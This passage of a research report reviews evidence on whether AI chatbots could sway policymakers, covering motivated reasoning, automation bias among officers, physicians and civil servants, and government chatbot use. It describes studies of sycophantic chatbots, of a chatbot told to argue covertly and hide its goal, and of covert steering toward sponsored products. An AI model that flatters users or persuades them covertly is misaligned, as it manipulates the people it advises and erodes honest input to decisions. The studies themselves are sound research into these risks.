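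Strong evidence raised officials' support by about one point on a seven-point scale (about 17 points on a 0 to 100 scale), while weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives found even strong evidence for cash assistance less convincing than liberals did, but ideology made little difference to how officials judged the evidence on two of the other policies. The quality of evidence seems to matter a lot to these officials, so honest persuasion would probably work better on them than an AI that makes many weak claims.

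### Why the findings differ

The difference between the tasks is probably the most important reason. The Danish councillors had to work out the answer themselves from raw numbers, and a hasty reading easily led to the wrong one. Lee's policymakers received the experts' conclusion. To reject it, they would have had to decide that the experts were wrong, which is harder to do without noticing.

The two sets of results are also compatible, because people can resist unwelcome evidence and still move towards it on average. Suppose councillors who read the elder-care table correctly move 10 points (an invented figure) towards the better supplier, and those who misread it move 10 points away. The strongest opponents of the right answer, 57% of whom read the table correctly, would then move 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 10 = 1.4 points towards it on average, and its strongest supporters would move 8.4. With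 a justification requirement, the opponents would move 1.2 points away from it and the supporters 9.6 points towards it. The same bias could therefore slow persuasion in one setting and reverse it in another.

Chatbots usually state a conclusion and then give reasons, as Lee's survey did, so the American results may be the better guide to how officials would respond to them. The Danish results are more relevant if an official gets raw figures from a chatbot and interprets them alone.

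The source of evidence also matters. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in 5,678 Spanish municipalities. The researchers sent local politicians research showing that a better Wikipedia page attracts tourists, a finding with no obvious political slant. The same information came from a left-wing or right-wing think tank, a left-wing or right-wing newspaper, or a research institution with no well-known politics. The researchers then checked whether each municipality's Wikipedia page improved.

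Towns that received information from a source sharing the local government's ideology were over 65% more likely to make the recommended changes than towns that received nothing. Information from a source with the opposing ideology had no detectable effect. Politicians were equally likely to open the full information whatever its source, so they were not simply ignoring their opponents' messages.

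In a follow-up survey, 1,600 Spanish policymakers learned that a policy that sounded beneficial had done harm. They updated their beliefs much more when the news came from a source on their own side, or one with no obvious politics, than when it came from the other side. A chatbot that seems politically neutral might therefore persuade politicians who would dismiss the same argument from a rival party's think tank. It would lose this advantage if politicians came to see it as partisan.

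The issue and the country could also explain part of the difference. Private provision is an old party dispute in Denmark, and politicians may find it easier to follow experts on questions where their party has less at stake. But in the companion experiment, councillors showed some bias even on road maintenance, a much less political subject on which citizens showed no clear bias. None of these experiments gave the same task to politicians in both Denmark and the United States, so the effect of the country is unknown.

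Unelected officials may be less biased than politicians, but researchers know less about them. For that reason, The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) focuses on local government employees, who often design and run programmes. The best available comparison comes from Banuri and colleagues, who tested aid officials with a similar table about the minimum wage. The officials' accuracy changed by about 1.5 points for each step on a ten-point scale of views about inequality, or 13 or 14 points from one end to the other. The gap among the Danish politicians was 35 points.

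The two gaps are only roughly comparable, since a person's view of inequality only imperfectly predicts their view of the minimum wage. But a smaller gap among civil servants would make sense, because they have a professional duty to be impartial, while politicians have a duty to represent their side. The Danish researchers cite a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when they assessed legal information. A profession that rewards impartiality may reduce motivated reasoning within its own field.

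### An adviser that agrees

An AI can also influence officials by supporting what they already believe. Motivated reasoners resist opposing arguments but welcome supporting ones, so a sycophantic adviser could make a politician's existing view harder to change.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether this happens to the public. They recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision alone, after a conversation of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar conversation with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

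Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and each model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average.

Yet conversations with the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The conversation reduced that distance by 0.22, or about a fifth. Few of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected this, and 82% thought a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

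The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the distance between the two sides. About 77% of its arguments supported the user, compared with 62% of the ordinary chatbot's. The extra sycophancy therefore removed the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect, but it did not make people's choices more extreme than if they had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn more from opposing arguments because they are less likely to have thought of them. For example, a chatbot might give eight arguments for a user's view and five against it. If the user had already thought of seven of the supporting arguments but only one of the opposing ones, the conversation adds one new argument for the view and four against it. A user who gives each new argument equal weight will become less sure of the original view.

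A politician might respond differently to the same conversation. If the politician dismisses three of the four new objections, one new argument remains on each side and the politician's position does not change. If the politician has already heard all five objections in parliamentary debates, the only new argument is a supporting one. Because of expertise and motivated reasoning, advice that moderates the public could therefore harden a politician's position. This is a prediction from the theory, and the experiment did not test it on politicians.

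The results on certainty are more worrying than those on choices. Talking to the ordinary chatbot made participants more certain that they had made the best decision, both in tasks with a correct answer and in tasks that depended on personal preference. It also made them more accurate in the tasks with a correct answer, so some of the extra confidence was justified. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the ordinary one but improved accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy was not always statistically clear. Civil servants would find it harder to correct a minister who became more certain without becoming more accurate.

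Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity or ego. Most of their tasks did not involve such questions, and participants had chosen their leaning only moments earlier, whereas a minister may have defended the same position for ten years. The researchers cite work by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

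The participants also had to use the chatbot the researchers gave them. Officials can choose their advisers, and Banuri and colleagues note that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers for their projects. An official who dislikes a chatbot's first answer can rephrase the question until they get one they like.

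## How officers, officials and professionals treat advice from a machine

Premise 4 requires policymakers both to encounter an AI and to heed its advice. In experiments, military cadets followed wrong advice from a machine less often than young members of the public did, and national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Physicians, however, did much worse when a chatbot's advice contained errors. Officials may start out warier than the public, but their wariness seems to depend on what they know about the system, and it could fade as systems improve.

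Most of this evidence concerns recommendations rather than arguments. A recommendation is an answer, such as "this aircraft is hostile" or "the chance of a coup is 20%". Without reasons, the recipient can only compare it with their own judgement and decide how far to trust the source. An argument supplies reasons, which can convince someone who distrusts the source. An official might ignore a foreign chatbot's unexplained forecast that sanctions will fail, but take seriously its claim that a neighbouring country has started buying the sanctioned goods, because the official can check it.

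People can also follow a recommendation without changing their minds about anything they care about. When asked to identify an aircraft, for example, few people have a prior opinion they are committed to. Experiments on recommendations are therefore useful evidence about trust in machines, but they don't measure how much an AI's arguments could change a position an official already holds.

### Right and wrong advice

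Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, name the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias also includes failing to act because a machine gave no warning, but the experiments described here don't test that.

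Researchers need to measure how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. Someone who ignored every recommendation would show no automation bias, but would miss out on all the good advice. Rejecting good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

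Other researchers define algorithm aversion as trusting a machine less than a person who gives the same advice. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, officers who followed 30% of a machine's wrong recommendations and 40% of a human analyst's would count as averse under this definition, even though they still accepted many of the machine's errors. This difference in definition explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

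### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

Kahn and colleagues directly compared future officers with the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part for a very small course bonus. The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The researchers kept only the 702 people who had attended university and were 25 or younger, so that the group would resemble the cadets.

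In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

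Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the public. The paper's summary tables list higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%). Among the public, the rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no clear difference to either group.

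The accuracy results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer by looking carefully. In these rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

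These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The design should have produced about 524 such trials for 236 cadets, and the paper counts 516. About half of those trials would have had wrong advice, so the chance of following wrong advice when it appeared was roughly double the reported figures. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the paper's estimates for trials with wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

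A more serious problem is that the aversion figures seem to count people as rejecting correct advice when their first answer was already correct and they had no reason to switch. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in the practice rounds, about 38 of the 44 percentage points would come from cadets who already agreed with the machine. We can therefore learn little from the similar aversion rates about how either group treats good advice that contradicts their first answer.

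### Skill, timing and rank

In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two options. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser, and following a wrong one may be bad luck rather than bias. Cadets more often had good reason to keep their first answer, so skill alone could explain why they switched less.

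Kahn and colleagues tried to rule out greater skill as the explanation by adjusting for practice scores, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 22 percentage points. The public's was 25, so most of the variation in their scores was probably luck. The adjustment may therefore have removed only a small part of the difference in skill.

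Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, which greater skill doesn't easily explain. This is the study's best evidence that they were judging the source, and it fits their stated views on AI. They were more likely than the public to see beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way.

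The public survey ran in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and the cadet survey ran in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. This is a good argument that the gap didn't affect skill, but a weaker one that it didn't affect trust in an AI adviser. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* found that people who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A public that has learned a little about AI since 2022 might now behave differently.

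The cadets were also junior, about 22 years old on average, and had never been responsible for a strike or a war plan. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the military draws its generals and admirals. In October 2023, the officers read about imaginary AI-enabled military technologies with randomly varied features and rated how much they trusted each one.

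On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. One senior officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but the senior officers, like the cadets, seem to want evidence that a system works before they trust it.

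These ratings measure attitudes towards hypothetical systems, many of them closer to weapons than to advisers. An officer who reports distrust in a survey might still accept a machine's recommendation when he or she is tired and a commander is waiting.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested decisions closer to those that officers make. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

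Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

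This is strong evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically trust a targeting machine more than a person. It is weaker evidence that they avoid following the machine's bad recommendations, because approval rates do not show which strikes were justified. Suppose personnel approve 70% of the strikes that officers recommend and 60% of those that a machine recommends, when only 40% are justified. They would be averse to the machine by one definition but would still approve too many of its targets. Some of the apparent aversion would also be good judgement if many of the machine's recommendations were bad.

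People may also behave differently in the field than in an experiment. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes the paper as citing reports that operators in Gaza approved recommendations from Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on Lavender was probably wrong, and that commanders had set the level of confidence they would accept. If operators did approve targets that quickly, workload and orders may matter more than their trust in the machine. People may also take more care when they know researchers are studying them than when they are working through a long list of targets.

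The result on detailed information is the most relevant to AI persuasion because chatbots usually explain their answers at length and add more explanation on request. Israeli personnel stopped preferring human sources when they received detailed information, so experiments with unexplained recommendations may overestimate officials' resistance to a chatbot. However, the extra detail seems to have appeared only in the second experiment, and other differences between the two experiments could have contributed to the result.

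Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. The participants also came from a country that had recently fought a major war using such systems, so their views of targeting technology may be unusual. Another reader, commenting under Schneier's post, notes that the paper found higher approval rates among participants who were vengeful towards the adversary, male or politically conservative. A person's readiness to strike may affect the decision as much as their trust in the machine.

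### Civil servants and stereotypes

Civil servants more often use machine advice to make decisions about people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether they would follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the first of three experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

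The second experiment, with 904 participants, replicated that result and tested selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. The researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction.

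The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. But it took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. If so, the result shows how officials behave after a very public warning, and their alertness could fade.

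Selective adherence is motivated reasoning applied to advice. The same official could accept a machine's advice in one case and dismiss it in another, depending on whether they liked the answer, so asking whether officials trust AI is too simple. A sycophantic chatbot could be more of a problem than the algorithms in these experiments, which produced fixed predictions, because it adapts its advice to what the user seems to want.

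### National security professionals who discounted everyone

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured trust on a continuous scale instead of counting whether people switched. Participants estimated a quantity, saw advice and then estimated again. The researchers calculated each person's weight on advice, the same quantity as the k in Vivalt and Coville's study of how policymakers update their beliefs. A forecaster who first says 30%, sees advice of 50% and revises to 36% has a weight on advice of 0.3. When the adviser is a randomly chosen person with similar knowledge, the most accurate strategy is usually to average the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, but people typically give such advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35.

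In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues found that ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They then recruited 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union.

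The online workers again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The professionals gave little weight to either, generally less than the usual 0.30, which reduced their accuracy. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the online workers did better with advice from an algorithm because they used it more.

The professionals seem to have trusted their own judgment too much, as one would expect from Hafner-Burton and colleagues' review of overconfidence among experts. They weren't singling out machines, so this isn't algorithm aversion. A chatbot would find it harder to influence such officials with a bare recommendation, and so would their own analysts.

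The accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice was poor for one of them. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, but sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline. The study is also dated, because its "algorithm" was an average of other people's estimates, not a system that could write, explain itself or answer questions. Professionals may still discount advice as they did then, but the experiment did not test whether they would discount a chatbot that gave reasons.

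*The End of the Policy Analyst?*, an older study by Safaei and Longo, asked two panels of retired senior public servants to judge briefing notes written by a machine, by a person, or by a machine with human editing. The researchers told only one panel that a machine had written some of the notes, so comparing the panels could separate the quality of a note from prejudice against its author. The language tools of the time couldn't write useful briefings on their own, although the panels thought the drafts might help human analysts. That finding about quality is out of date, but repeating the study with a current model would show whether senior officials rate a good briefing lower when they know a machine wrote it.

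### Physicians and wrong advice from chatbots

Researchers have tested physicians with the kind of system that officials now use, although physicians are not policymakers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

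*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if performance on the rest was unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

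The 14 points probably overstate the harm from automation bias. The comparison group received correct recommendations for every case, while the other group received wrong ones in three. The difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two. Even so, these physicians did worse despite their training and free choice, and few officials have had 20 hours of instruction in how chatbots go wrong.

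Reading the AI's reasons does not reliably help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received misleading answers from a language model often kept their original diagnosis or did worse. Showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but they are a reason for caution about the Israeli finding, because explanations may make people trust a machine as much as a person whether or not the machine is right.

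Physicians have also gained little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

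That result comes from an older model and is best treated as historical. Later trials have found modest improvements, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI. It also isn't clear that the physicians in 2024 distrusted the model. They may have asked it poor questions or overlooked useful parts of its answers.

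The medical trials suggest that professionals can rely both too little and too much on the same technology. An official might ignore a chatbot when it contradicts a judgement they are confident in, but rely on it too much when the question is unfamiliar and time is short. Measuring only the average level of trust would miss both errors.

### Warning people about a chatbot's bias

All the experiments above tested recommendations. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, whose participants each discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, tested what distrust does to an argument. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison randomly assigned people to one of four groups before the conversation:

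- One group received no warning.
- One read a general warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.
- One read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side the participant opposed.
- One read the same partisan warning, with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the opposing party.

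*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that, without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the longest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less persuasion (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 22.1% with that warning, down from 34.4% without one. The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The general warning had no detectable effect, so a standard notice that AI can make mistakes would probably do little to protect a ministry.

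The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped listening. Officials might do the same, and they would probably have better counterarguments than the average survey volunteer. However, the researchers found no sign that the effect of a warning depended on how much people said they knew about the topic.

Still, 72% of the persuasion remained after people had read the strongest warning the researchers could write without deceiving them. Distrust of the source weakens an argument much less than it would weaken a bare recommendation, which people must judge almost entirely by how much they trust the source. If officials reacted to the warning as the public did, a conversation that would otherwise move them 10 points would move them about 7.

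The experiment measured belief immediately after one short conversation, on questions where the AI argued for the view of most academic economists. A warning might work better against weak arguments than against sound ones, and it might be less effective if the user sees it once and then uses the chatbot for a year.

### Whether wariness would last

Officials' wariness will probably decline if the systems they use prove accurate. The cadets relied more on an adviser with a good testing record, and the senior officers reported more trust in precise systems. That is sensible, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

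*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

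Experience helped, but more than half of the experts' ratings were wrong when the machine was wrong. The system was simulated and its error rate after the first ten images was high, so the figures don't measure how often such mistakes happen in hospitals. They do suggest that a bad suggestion can mislead specialists after only ten good ones.

Logg and colleagues describe earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make an error, but were more forgiving of human errors. The civil servants tested after the childcare benefits scandal may have been cautious for the same reason. If so, officials' trust in algorithms could rise while a system works well and drop sharply after each scandal, and a survey of their attitudes in one year would be a poor guide to their attitudes the next.

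When a system becomes more accurate and officials trust it more, they can make fewer mistakes overall but become easier to mislead through tampering. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and wary officials follow 20% of the wrong ones. They make two mistakes. If an improved system gives only one wrong recommendation in 100, and trusting officials follow 80% of the wrong ones, they make 0.8 mistakes on average. But someone who tampered with the system to insert a false recommendation would now succeed 80% of the time instead of 20%.

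Officials can't easily learn when to be wary of a machine's policy advice. A radiologist can compare a machine's suggestion with a biopsy, but an official may wait years to find out whether advice on sanctions was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise. Officials will mostly see a chatbot do well on tasks with results they can check quickly, such as summarising a report or finding a statistic. They could then come to trust its arguments about what the government should do, even though nobody has checked its record on those. No experiment has yet followed officials for long enough to find out whether this happens.

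## From a conversation with an AI to a government decision

Premise 4 requires policymakers to be willing to heed AI and to encounter it in conditions like those of the experiments, where people discussed one policy with a chatbot for several minutes. Ordinary chatbot use is rarely like that, and hidden persuasion during ordinary use has had very little effect on the public. Officials may be more exposed than the public because they ask chatbots about the policies they work on. Even if nobody tries to persuade them, a slant in a widely used model could reach many offices at once. A good experiment supports Premise 5, that a changed view changes a decision, but it involved a cheap and uncontroversial policy.

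### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used the custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view when the economic policy came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had the single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a divisive policy, the attitude shifts would be about 1 and 11 points. Other experiments found shifts close to 11 points, so these participants do not seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

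Kalla attributes the small average shift to limited exposure, since a chatbot cannot make its users discuss economic policy and most people use one for other things. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, and each of those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla measured. The average would be the same if everyone had a conversation that was a tenth as persuasive. An official who asks about the policy every week could move a long way if exposure is the limit, but would move little if covert arguments are weak.

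Other experiments give some support to the exposure explanation. In *Just the Facts*, where an AI lowered belief even without instructions to persuade, a version with short replies used half as many words and made about a third fewer factual claims, but wasn't clearly less persuasive. Hiding its goal probably didn't weaken Kalla's chatbot either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 1,500 people in Britain who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label, and others saw a label that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion, so hiding it should have made Kalla's chatbot more persuasive.

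Neither experiment answers the question, because the chatbots in both discussed the chosen topic throughout. A chatbot that has to fit an argument about tariffs into an answer about household budgeting has less room to develop it. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

Hidden influence can be strong when people use an AI to make a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 participants picked an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Few people have a settled view about which e-book they want, so this choice is easy to influence. But an official who asks a chatbot to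 shortlist ways of regulating a new industry may not have a settled view either.

### Why little persuasion is visible outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in daily life as it is in studies, its effects should already be visible. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters, but one reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

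The election results are weak evidence about conversations, because an advertisement made with AI cannot answer a viewer's objections and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The reply rate is more informative. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and the conversation moves each of them by 10 points, the average shift among targeted voters is 0.17 points, so a chatbot could be as persuasive as the experiments suggest without causing a noticeable swing in an election.

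Researchers who find large effects in experiments, such as those reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, largely accept the point about attention, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that most studies require participants to be exposed to the AI and ignore whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to use AI this way. Voters who object may not reply at all.

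Yet AI could be worth using even if it reaches few people, because human campaigners also struggle to reach people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with standard campaign methods, counting both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods.

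Campaigns have also only begun to try chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting during the midterms with chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. People now also take political questions to chatbots on their own. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports a survey in one country where nearly one in five said they had changed their opinion of an issue or politician after using a chatbot. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so this is only weak evidence that chatbots persuaded them.

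The two sides disagree more about how many people will ever have a conversation with an AI than about how persuasive such a conversation is. The proportion could be much higher among officials who use chatbots for work.

### How ministers and officials use chatbots

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, studied chatbot use in the German, Swiss and British governments. At that rate, Wildberger would use chatbots for 40 to 80 hours over eight working weeks, compared with 14 minutes for a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

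*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the London think tank Institute for Government, describes three specialised tools that British civil servants were using around the start of 2025. Redbox summarises policy documents and had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and the science and technology department. Consult groups the public's responses to consultations, and Parlex helps teams plan how to get a bill through Parliament. Singapore's government has a chatbot for research and drafting, and another tool for generating ideas.

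*The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 37 senior Australian public servants from 22 agencies, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Their agencies used AI to summarise documents, search internal guidance, write code for economic models and suggest ideas, sometimes much like a web search. Some interviewees expected AI to transform policy work, while others thought it overhyped. Many were cautious because of Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

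These interviews are better evidence of what officials do with AI than of how many use it, because Hart and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI in policy work and found some of them through referrals. The interviews are also nearly two years old. Tech Policy Press has since reported, in *Governments are using AI to draft legislation*, that the US federal government plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules.

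Official records only partly show how ministers and their staff use chatbots. AlgorithmWatch asked under freedom of information law about Wildberger's chatbot use and was told that he does not use chatbots "in his capacity as Digital Minister". The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellor's office had not answered a request made in January. British journalists obtained some records, but the government blocked later requests. Hart and colleagues found that staff also use free tools without authorisation, which would not appear on official lists of approved software. AlgorithmWatch calls its findings preliminary impressions, not a systematic review.

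### How officials' exposure differs

Officials ask chatbots about different things than Kalla's participants did. A trade official discusses trade with a chatbot for work, so a slant on trade could affect many of the answers. Officials also choose the questions, so they could avoid a slanted argument by asking only for a statistic, or invite one by asking which policy is best.

Years of use need not produce an ever larger effect, because opinions also drift back. Suppose that eight weeks of hidden persuasion adds 1 point, about what Kalla found, and that 40% of the accumulated shift fades every eight weeks. That is roughly the rate implied by Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, if opinions drift back at a steady rate. The shift then approaches a ceiling:

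ceiling = points added in each period ÷ share that fades in each period = 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points

An official would nearly reach that ceiling within a year, and ten more years would add almost nothing. But if the topic came up five times as often and each exposure had the same effect, the ceiling would be 12.5 points. How often an official discusses the topic would therefore matter much more than how many years they had used the chatbot. No experiment has measured either number in officials, who may have heard the arguments before.

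A minister who never opens a chatbot can still be exposed to its output through staff. An adviser might ask a model for the main options on housing, pick the three that look best and put them in a briefing. The minister sees only the briefing, not which options the model left out. Persuasion of this kind is weaker than in a conversation because the model can't respond to the minister's doubts, but leaving out an option can influence a decision without changing the minister's mind.

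AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for officials, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, apply whenever a chatbot's selection of material, framing of arguments or emphasis might influence a decision based on its output. This is a better test than whether an AI wrote the final text, because an official could rewrite every sentence and still use only the material the chatbot selected.

### The same slant in many offices

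If many offices use the same model, and it tends to favour one side of a question, they may all receive advice with the same slant. This can happen without any company or government intending it.

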